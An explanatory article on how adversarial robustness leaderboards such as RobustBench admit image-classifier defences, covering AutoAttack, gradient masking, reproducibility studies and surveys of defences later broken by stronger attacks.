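# Admission criteria and reproducibility rules for adversarial robustness benchmarks

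## What a robustness leaderboard measures and why entry is controlled

A robustness leaderboard is a public table that ranks machine-learning models by how often they still answer correctly after someone has altered their inputs to cause errors. RobustBench, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the reference benchmark of the field, covers image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Anyone can measure a classifier's ordinary accuracy by running it on the test images and counting the right answers, but robustness can't be measured this directly for a model of realistic size. Maintainers have to attack the model and count how many answers are still correct, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Most rules about who may enter a leaderboard, and with what evidence, exist because of this problem.

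### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. A classifier f gives every class a score for an image x and picks the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, then x + δ is an adversarial example when f picks a different class for it and the change δ (one number for each colour value in the image) belongs to the set Δ of allowed changes.

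The threat model specifies what Δ contains and what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes an attacker who knows the model completely. White-box attacks use this knowledge, while black-box attacks use only the model's outputs.

Most published work limits the size of δ by a norm, a mathematical measure of length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Digital images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) allows every value to change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), the usual limit is 4/255, or about 1.6%. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the CIFAR-10 limit is 0.5 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker can change a single value by half its range or all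 3,072 values in the image by a little over 2 steps each.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took these limits from earlier literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true class should not change within the limit. They concede that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, where attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit.

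### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For n test images:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images xᵢ for which f picks yᵢ on xᵢ + δ, for every δ in Δ)

The condition "for every δ" makes the quantity hard to compute. Even if the attacker may only use whole steps, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Some methods avoid checking every variant, but Croce and colleagues note that exact methods do not scale to large models. They also note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

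Checking every δ is impossible, so an attack searches for one that makes the model misclassify the image. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the altered image. A failed search does not prove robustness, because it may have missed a δ that works. The surviving images therefore include all the truly robust ones plus any for which the attack missed a successful δ, so their share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

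In a hypothetical test, a model correctly classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images. A first attack makes it misclassify 3,000 of those, leaving a score of 60%. A second attack, run on the remaining 6,000, causes 200 more errors and lowers the score to 58%, although the model has not changed. A rival model that scores 59% after each attack would rank below the first model after one attack and above it after two.

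The same thing happens in the README of the RobustBench software, where Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model gets 46 right. One attack breaks 19 of these and leaves 27, or 54%; the next breaks one more and leaves 26, or 52%. A simpler attack from another software library had left 58%. (Fifty images are far too few to judge the model, which keeps 59.53% on the full test set.)

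Robustness scores depend on the attacks used, so some researchers now benchmark the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a framework that runs many attacks on the same models and grades each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined.

Certified defences provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. They prove mathematically, for individual inputs, that no allowed change alters the model's answer, and the bound is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof. An input without a proof may still be robust, so the bound is often far too low, especially if the model wasn't trained with certification in mind. When a model has both a lower bound from proofs and an upper bound from attacks, the two can be close together. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free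 Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The paper's attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Few models have bounds this close, and RobustBench ranks by upper bounds alone.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image or a random point near it and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the model gets closer to an error. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss fastest. PGD takes a step in that direction, moves the image back inside the limit if it is outside, and repeats.

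Gradient masking is a property of a defence that makes this procedure fail without making the model robust. It can arise by accident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When the model is extremely confident, that probability is so close to 1 that the gradient shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every coordinate. They divided the model's raw class scores by a constant, which didn't change its decisions, and the same attack then gave a much lower and more accurate robustness figure. On another CIFAR-10 model, an attack of this family left accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with a different loss. A leaderboard that relied on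 the cross-entropy result would have ranked a model with no robustness near the top.

Masking also arises when the model's output jumps instead of changing smoothly, or when the model involves chance. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for one defence by someone who has studied how it works. Such an attack can be simple. Croce and colleagues evaluated one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, and a standard set of attacks cut this to 18.50%. Gradients were of little use against the defence, so they reran the one attack in the set that doesn't need them, using 30 random starting points instead of one. This reduced robust accuracy to 7.40%.

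Adaptive attacks are the more thorough test, but they take expert time, and the outcome depends on who carries them out. Published surveys of broken defences have repeatedly shown that researchers who attack their own defence adaptively can miss weaknesses that outsiders later find. A leaderboard with a hundred entries would need a hundred separate investigations of uneven quality, and its ranking would partly reflect how much effort went into each one.

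### How AutoAttack works

RobustBench runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on every model. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence. Each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image survives only if all four fail on it.

| Attack | What it uses | What it does | Budget | Largest shortfall when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
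| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | Looks for any wrong class | One run of 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted DLR loss | Gradients | Pushes towards a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Gradients | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

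The last column gives the largest gap Croce and Hein found, across 49 models, between the robust accuracy measured with each attack and that measured with the best of the four. Every attack except the second fails badly on at least one model, and even the second can overestimate robust accuracy by more than the difference between many neighbouring models in a ranking. The attacks work as a set because they fail on different models.

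APGD (Auto-PGD) automatically adjusts the step size, the setting that PGD users most often get wrong. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks progress at fixed points in the run. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not reduced then. This lets it search the permitted region widely at first and refine the result later.

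The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with the masking that confident models cause. Logits are the raw class scores. With z_y the logit of the correct class, z_t that of the target class and z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ the highest logits in descending order, the targeted form is:

loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Multiplying every logit by the same constant doesn't change this loss, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. A defence therefore can no longer flatten the gradient simply by inflating its logits. When the gradient carries no useful information, neither this loss nor a better step size helps, and the fallback is Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

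None of AutoAttack's four attacks needs adjusting for each model, which makes it better suited to a leaderboard than a stronger attack that must be tuned by hand. A submitter and a maintainer who run AutoAttack on the same model should get nearly the same number. Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four random seeds each, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 percentage points. The running time is also predictable. Those models took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor, with weak models finishing sooner because few images reach the later attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) similarly attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks that the attacks have converged, and diverse set of attacks.

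Departures from the protocol affect the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computing time, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench. The models in that study can still be compared with one another because they all went through the same reduced test, but their scores cannot be compared directly with those on the leaderboard.

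Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim it is the ultimate attack. A weakness of any fixed test is that designers know in advance exactly what their defences must withstand.

### RobustBench

Eight researchers, mainly at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University, wrote the RobustBench paper. They include Croce and Hein, so the benchmark's standard attack comes partly from its own founders. The founders have promised to replace it if another parameter-free attack consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. The code repository dates from 19 June 2020, according to the *RobustBench* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a software index. The paper followed that autumn and appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, when the leaderboards held more than 120 evaluations.

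The project keeps separate leaderboards for different threat models. It has ℓ∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes) and ImageNet, and an ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10. Others cover common corruptions such as fog or noise. These involve no attacker and are scored by average accuracy on the corrupted images, so weak attacks are not a problem. For ImageNet, the maintainers fixed a random subset of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images because attacking all of them would take too much computation.

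An entry in a norm-bounded table shows accuracy on unaltered images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any accepted evaluation has found. It also gives the architecture and marks the use of extra training data, which confers a clear advantage. In late 2020, RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed the top CIFAR-10 entry under the ℓ∞ limit at 65.87%. The project's README, which is undated but includes entries from as late as 2024, lists the best model at 73.71% for CIFAR-10, 42.66% for CIFAR-100 and 59.68% for ImageNet. The Model Zoo offers many of the listed models for download in a common format.

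At the time of the paper, Croce and colleagues ran RobustBench on free web hosting, a storage plan at two dollars a month and their own research groups' processors. A team with so few resources cannot investigate every submission from scratch, and it said so early. On the 2020 RobustBench website, it argued that one can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if one restricts the models considered. In the later README, Croce and colleagues repeat the argument but qualify it to "mostly without adaptive attacks".

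### What a maintainer has to decide

Restricting entry is part of the measurement because AutoAttack gives a useful upper bound on robust accuracy only for models on which its four attacks work reasonably well. Scores for other models in the same column would not mean the same thing. Eligibility depends on the kind of defence and has to be settled before any evaluation is run. RobustBench excludes three kinds that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust.

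Entry controls also concern what the submitter provides. With a public description of the method, readers know what the score belongs to and attackers can look for weak points. With the exact model that produced the claimed figure, maintainers can check the figure themselves instead of taking the submitter's word for it, and can test whether the score holds under stronger attacks.

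## Evidence that published robustness results fail to reproduce or hold up

Maintainers cannot rely on robust accuracy figures copied from published papers. Researchers who have checked such figures report two different problems. Some figures can't be reproduced outside the original team because the code, the trained weights or some of the settings are missing. Others are easy to reproduce, but a stronger attack then shows that they were much too high.

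### Failed reproduction and overestimation

People use the word "reproducible" for both problems. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) found it often unclear which meaning a paper intends, and proposed dividing reproducibility research into eight topic areas. The US National Academies' narrower definition is more useful here. It requires an independent team to get consistent results using the same code, data and computing environment. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) adopt this definition in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, and note its main limitation, which is that such a check doesn't look for errors in the computation, so faulty code will give the same faulty result to everyone who runs it.

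*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in the colour either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so the model has no usable gradient. The defence's inventors designed an attack for this encoding, trained a CIFAR-10 model to withstand it and reported a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues ran the same attack on a model of the same kind and also measured 80%. Under a stronger attack that they designed, accuracy fell to 30%.

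The published result was therefore reproducible but about 50 percentage points too high. The original paper also tested adversarial examples made on a different model, which cut accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who can't see inside the model should do worse than one who can.

Requiring submitters to hand over their checkpoint deals with failed reproduction, because maintainers can run the exact model. Gaps in the training description then no longer affect the score, though they still matter to anyone who wants to train a new model by the same method. But this requirement would not have exposed the overestimated robustness of thermometer encoding, because maintainers who reran the original attack would have confirmed the 80%. To catch overestimation, maintainers have to run an attack that the submitter didn't choose, accept stronger results from outsiders later,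 and reject defences on which they know their attack to be unreliable. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, and Croce and colleagues cite thermometer encoding as an example.

A benchmark needs the checkpoint even when the submitter uses a strong attack. If a submitter runs AutoAttack privately and doesn't release the weights, the attack is a sound choice, but nobody else can check the result.

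### Results that outsiders cannot rebuild

The most detailed count for adversarial-example defences is a by-product of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. The team needed as many working defences as possible, and narrowed the literature down in stages.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Nearly all papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years | 612,495 |
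| Possibly about adversarial machine learning, according to a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defences, according to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI | 1,652 |
| Certainly defences, with public code, and different enough from one another, according to a manual check | 211 |
| Reproducible after a few hours of manual work | 46 |

The drop from 1,652 papers to 211 does not show how many researchers share their code. Carlini and colleagues deliberately let doubtful papers through at the GPT-4o stage, so an unknown number of the 1,652 weren't about defences. In the next stage they removed near-duplicates as well as papers without code.

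In the last step, the team tried to run the public code for all 211 papers and could not get it to work for 165 of them (78%). Most of these failures came from outdated software libraries or from missing instructions for installing the code or training a new model. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not accusing anyone of an error, and that in many cases they could not assemble a working set of Python packages. A longer effort, or more help from the original authors, would presumably have got some of the 165 working. The other 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some propose several defences and other researchers had reimplemented some of the defences.

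Weights alone would not have solved these problems, since a checkpoint is useful only with working code that defines the model. Old software also hinders attackers. The collection includes 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and none of the language models that Carlini and colleagues tried in early 2025 broke any of them. The language models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Some defences may therefore keep a good published robustness figure mainly because few people can still run their code.

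Olszewski and colleagues cover a broader field. They tried to collect every paper that uses machine learning from four leading computer-security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found 744. These include work on malware detection, password guessing and cookie notices, so the counts are evidence more about research habits in the wider field than about robustness claims specifically.

The team looked for each paper's code in the paper itself, through search engines and on the authors' websites, and found it for 298 of the 744 papers (40%). Of these code packages, 56% did not run within an hour of setup and debugging. Only 20%, or about 8% of all the papers, ran and gave results within 5% of the published ones. The rest ran but gave different results, or lacked an argument or output that the team needed for the comparison.

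Researchers often couldn't have rebuilt the models from the text alone either. Hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers, are missing from 267 papers and only partly described in another 165. In 168 papers, there is no usable description of how the model was trained.

Trained models were scarcer than code, with only 17% of the 298 packages including one. When a package had no trained model, Olszewski and colleagues trained one themselves for at most ten hours, because some of the original training would have taken months. Stopping early may be enough to make a model miss the published figure, so some of the mismatches may be weak evidence about the original work. For one package that included trained models, the team reproduced the results in under ten minutes. This is only one example, but the time saved explains why a leaderboard with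 few staff would ask for weights.

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found even lower rates. The team examined 2,009 papers on all security topics from four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023. They found code or data for 579 (29%) and got 35% of those to run. Only 3.9% of the papers came with material that reproduced the results, although the team allowed a 10% difference this time. They also found 56 dead links to code, more than half of them from papers published in the previous four years.

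Some of these conferences have artefact evaluation committees, which test the code behind accepted papers and award badges. Participation is voluntary. The 2023 study found no statistically significant change in code availability (p = 0.068) after 2020, when USENIX Security became the first of the four conferences it covered to set up a committee. The 2025 study compared two conferences that had had committees since 2017, ACSAC and WiSec, with two that had none. At ACSAC, more than 90% of the artefacts eventually went through the committee and 40% ran. WiSec's artefacts were roughly on a par with those of the conferences without committees. Participation was much higher at ACSAC, which suggests that voluntary checks do little unless most authors take part. A leaderboard is in a stronger position because it can make the check a condition of listing.

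If the code works but the weights are missing, outsiders can retrain the model, but the new model's score may differ from the original by chance. *SoK* (2025) shows how large this variation can be in a neighbouring field, defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. In repeated runs of one experiment on CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy hardly changed for most defences, but the attack's success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. Three of the defences the paper covers didn't finish within ten hours. These results can't be applied directly to adversarial examples, but they are a reason not to call a published figure wrong based on one retrained model.

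Reruns can also closely match published results. *Landseer* (2026), which describes a framework for combining several machine-learning defences, reports reruns that deviated from the published values by no more than 3%. The team kept each defence's original optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights during training) and learning-rate schedule. *Landseer* notes that if these were changed, a difference in robustness might come from them and not from the defence. Reproduction therefore seems to fail mostly because material is missing or no longer usable. When working code and the original settings are available, outsiders can often get close to the published number, but a close match doesn't show whether that number would hold up against a better attack.

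### The 2018 and 2020 surveys of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined every paper accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. There were nine, including one whose method was for detecting adversarial examples and was not intended as a defence. The researchers attacked each method within the limits set in its own paper, so the defences did not fail merely because the threat model had changed.

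Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The techniques they used depended on what was wrong with the gradient:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, as thermometer encoding does. The attack runs the defence unchanged to get its answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation of the awkward step when it computes the gradient. The same technique worked on a defence that compresses or filters images before classifying them. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced its published results of up to 60% or more on ImageNet, then reduced accuracy to 0%.
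- Other defences involve chance, so a gradient from one run is misleading for the next. One resizes and pads every image at random. Its authors' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger version as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.
- A third group runs a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, had a claimed robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. An attack that approximated the cleaning step left 9%.

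The partial break was Defense-GAN, a similar image-cleaning defence for handwritten digits. The attack succeeded on 45% of images, which left 55% accuracy.

Two defences, adversarial training and a close variant, kept their claimed figures. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. This method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the usual ℓ∞ limit. Adding thermometer encoding made it worse, as the encoded model, which was adversarially trained against a weaker attack, kept 30%.

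Only four of the nine defences had complete public code, so Athalye and colleagues wrote and released their own implementations. For PixelDefend, they used a newer generative model than the original paper used, because a trained copy was available. The 9% was therefore measured on a close variant of the published defence. With the original checkpoint, they could have tested the model that produced the 46%.

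Robustness results still failed to hold up after researchers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Nearly all new defence papers included such an attack by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the original claim. This time the code was available for every defence, publicly or on request, so missing material played little part in the outcome.

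One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image then switch different parts of the network on and off, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the model's behaviour a short distance away. The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for its adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of their attack.

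Croce and colleagues evaluated the same defence for RobustBench, and AutoAttack left it at 18.50%. The two teams probably tested different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest how much a fixed attack can miss.

Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much. The claimed detection rate was 71.4% for adversarial examples within the 8/255 limit. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from a different class. The detector caught 17% of these, and a more elaborate version caught 10%. When they also made the altered images stable under noise, the detector caught none.

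Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. The teams that proposed the defences had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to all thirteen teams. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) leaves open that the ideas behind the defences have value, since a better version of a defence might still add some robustness. But it concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A leaderboard that depends on one automatic attack is open to this objection, and the paper's results also show that it can't rely on submitters' own adaptive evaluations instead.

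### Re-evaluation with one fixed attack

The two surveys put a great deal of expert effort into a few defences. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they instead ran it with the same settings on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. They used the original weights where these were public or the model's authors sent them, and otherwise retrained the model with its authors' code.

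AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 models and larger than 30 for 8 of them. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

The results for the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 fall into two groups. Sixteen changed by less than 6 points, while the other nine dropped by 11.5 to 40 points and lost much or nearly all of the robustness claimed for them. The median drop across all 25 was about 4 points, so the typical paper had used an attack that was somewhat too weak.

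The large drops were concentrated among the highest claims, as a ranking of the same 25 models shows:

| Rank by reported accuracy | Reported | Under AutoAttack | Change in points | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.70% | 36.45% | −32.25 | 17 |
| 2 | 66.90% | 26.93% | −39.97 | 22 |
| 3 | 62.50% | 59.53% | −2.97 | 1 |
| 4 | 60.60% | 36.64% | −23.96 | 16 |
| 5 | 58.60% | 29.35% | −29.25 | 21 |

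Four of the five models with the best reported figures finished 16th or lower. All four also finished below the plain adversarially trained model that had survived the 2018 survey, which came tenth with 44.04%. This is what one would expect if a weak evaluation is an easier route to a record than a better model. A leaderboard that copied figures from papers would have put two badly overestimated models at the top. (Some authors had measured their figures on only part of the test set, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 24 to 40 points.)

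Models with random components did worse on average. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on models from three papers, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven and more than 25 in three. RobustBench later excluded such models.

Croce and colleagues made a similar comparison for RobustBench, plotting the accuracy each paper reported against the accuracy AutoAttack measured for 54 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack measured lower accuracy for almost all of them, and the robustness of several published defences had been greatly overestimated. The study adds less independent evidence than its size suggests, because the 2020 re-evaluation used the same attack, was carried out by two of the same researchers, and included some of the same models. It does show that large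 overestimates also occur among defences that mostly satisfy the leaderboard's eligibility restrictions.

By 2021 the top of the leaderboard looked very different. The three best entries had AutoAttack scores of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%, close to the 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58% their authors had reported. The authors had already used AutoAttack and another strong attack, so close agreement was to be expected. It confirms that they ran the test correctly, but not that a new attack would do no better. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a paper about a different field, image-robustness research used to struggle with poor reproducibility and defences that soon fell, and common threat models, standard software and public leaderboards made its results more reliable. The three entries fit that account, although authors who tested this thoroughly may have reported accurate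 figures even before those changes.

### Why these counts are not failure rates for the field

Neither "seven of nine" nor "thirteen of thirteen" is a reliable estimate of the chance that a published defence will fail. The 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to providing one, because it included every paper that met their criteria. But it covered only nine papers from one conference in one year, when few researchers knew how to test a defence.

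Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences in their 2020 survey to illustrate different ideas, not to represent the field. When they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They settled the list before they knew the outcomes and reported every result, so they did not hide any defence that survived. Still, a collection of unusual ideas is likely to contain a higher proportion of failures than the literature as a whole. Dozens of papers offer small variations on adversarial training, the approach that has held up best, and a rule of one defence per idea excludes nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues applied a similar rule in *AutoAdvExBench*, so their 78% figure may not hold for the many defences they excluded as too similar.

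Other kinds of selection have the opposite effect. Croce and Hein mention that several authors didn't answer their request or could supply neither a model nor code, so those defences are missing from the re-evaluation. If researchers are less willing to share work that they suspect is fragile, the true share of overestimated results is higher than the published counts suggest. The available data don't show how strong this effect is.

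Publication habits also obscure how many defences fail. Carlini and colleagues explain that the research community rarely considers breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at a time. Carlini and colleagues also count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. In 2021, Croce and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial examples at over 3,000. These two counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because many of those papers don't propose a defence and most defences have never faced a serious independent attack.

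The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both surveys and *AutoAdvExBench*, and Croce and Hein co-wrote both large comparisons with AutoAttack. This matters less for findings of overestimated robustness than it would in most fields, because anyone with the model can confirm a successful attack. A failed reproduction is harder to confirm, because another team with more time or older software might succeed.

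## Deciding which kinds of defence may enter

RobustBench requires a classifier to meet three conditions before it runs AutoAttack on it. The classifier's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop to reach its answer. Croce and colleagues chose these rules because defences that stopped standard attacks but later failed against adaptive ones often had the features the rules exclude.

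### Gradients that are not zero

A defence might turn every colour value below 128 into black (0) and every other value into white (255), then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. The PGD attack computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each value. If a value is 124, changing it to 124.001 still produces black, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The same is true of nearly every value in the image. PGD therefore has no direction to move in and returns the image unchanged, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

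The defence may have made the model easier to fool. Under the usual 8/255 limit, an attacker can raise a pixel from 124 to 132. The defence turns 124 into black and 132 into white, so a change of 8 steps in the image becomes a change of 255 steps in the classifier's input.

An attacker can handle such cases with backward-pass approximation, which Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. The attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The gradient then shows whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss, and the attacker can push a value of 124 past the rounding threshold.

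An attack that needs a suitable approximation chosen for each defence is hard to build into a standard test. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, but Croce and colleagues point out that gradient-free attacks are generally weaker. A model that only Square Attack could test would therefore face a weaker evaluation than the other models in the table. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defence with competitive robustness that relied solely on zero gradients, so they expected to lose little by excluding such defences.

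The words "in general" matter because ordinary networks also have places where the gradient vanishes. The README lists the model MeanSparse second for CIFAR-10, at 73.10%. MeanSparse modifies a trained network to remove small deviations of internal values from their averages. No gradient passes through the values it flattens, but gradients still pass through the others. The rule sets no limit on how much flattening is allowed.

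### The same answer every time

The simplest randomised defence adds fresh random noise to each image before classifying it. This gives the attack unreliable gradients, and it also means that the quantity the leaderboard is supposed to measure no longer has a single definition.

Suppose that a model classifies one particular image correctly on 80% of runs. Nobody has altered the image. Whether the model is "correct" on it depends on how many tries the attacker gets:

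| What the model must do to be counted as correct | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly once | 80% |
| Answer correctly 2 times in a row | 64% |
| Answer correctly 5 times in a row | 33% |
| Answer correctly 10 times in a row | 11% |
| Answer correctly 20 times in a row | 1% |
| Answer correctly by majority vote over 101 runs | Almost 100% |
| Answer correctly for every possible draw of the noise | 0% |

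If the model behaves like this on every test image, it scores 80% when the attacker gets one try and 64% when the attacker gets two. A deterministic model that is right on 70% of the images scores 70% in both cases, so allowing a second try reverses their ranking.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula. If a model is correct with probability p on each run, the probability that it is correct on all of N independent runs is p to the power N, which falls towards zero as N grows unless p is 1. For a deterministic model, p is either 0 or 1, so repetition changes nothing. The paper tests this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, it compares the defence with a version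 that reuses the same noise every time. An attacker who resubmitted the same image did better against the random version at every setting, including the original design's 100 copies per vote.

AutoAttack's code has this problem. It classifies each image once at the start and again after each of the four attacks, and drops the image after any error. Even if no attack changed the image, the model in the example would have to classify it correctly five times in a row, which it would do only 33% of the time. The score would then be too low if the evaluator meant to judge the model on single runs.

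Unreliable gradients inflate the robustness score of a randomised defence. The gradient changes with every draw of the noise, so successive steps of an attack partly cancel out. Averaging the gradient over many draws corrects for this. Athalye and colleagues used this method, known as expectation over transformation, in 2018. Averaging 20 draws cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5 but takes 20 times as much computation.

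Croce and colleagues accept that averaging often works, but cite the 2020 survey by Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that it isn't always enough. The noise may not protect models much anyway, since Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most defences that randomly transform their input lack enough randomness to withstand even PGD.

### No optimisation loop

Some defences run a new optimisation for every image they classify. A minimal example changes the image in 40 small steps to lower some measure of how unnatural it looks, then classifies the result. Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken in the 2018 survey, is one of these defences.

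Attacking such a model with ordinary gradients requires tracing how a change in the original image carries through all 40 steps. By the chain rule, the gradient contains a product of 40 factors, one for each step. If every factor were 0.8, the product would be about 0.0001 and the gradient would almost vanish. With factors of 1.2, it would be nearly 1,500. The computer also has to keep every step's intermediate results in memory, and some steps may have no derivative.

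An attacker can get around this with little compute by treating the whole loop as if it left the image unchanged, as in backward-pass approximation. But Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, warn that this approximation can be weak when there are many steps. RobustBench's founders therefore expected such defences to need combinations of hand-built losses. For the minimal example, an attacker might combine a term that rewards a wrong answer with one that rewards images the clean-up loop leaves unchanged, but another defence would need different terms.

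Running time is also an obstacle. The nine defences that Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined took 2 to 518 times as long to classify an image as their underlying models. RobustBench's founders timed AutoAttack on four ordinary models, and it took 1.6 to 15.1 hours per model. If those models had taken 518 times as long to run, the same test would have taken between five weeks and almost eleven months on one processor.

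### A four-line defence that stops standard attacks

A defence needs little to defeat a fixed test. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with a preliminary round of three fixed attacks, and an appendix to the paper illustrates the problem with a deliberately worthless defence written in four lines of code. The defence adds random noise to the image, runs an ordinary classifier, and replaces the class scores with a 1 for the winning class and a 0 for every other class.

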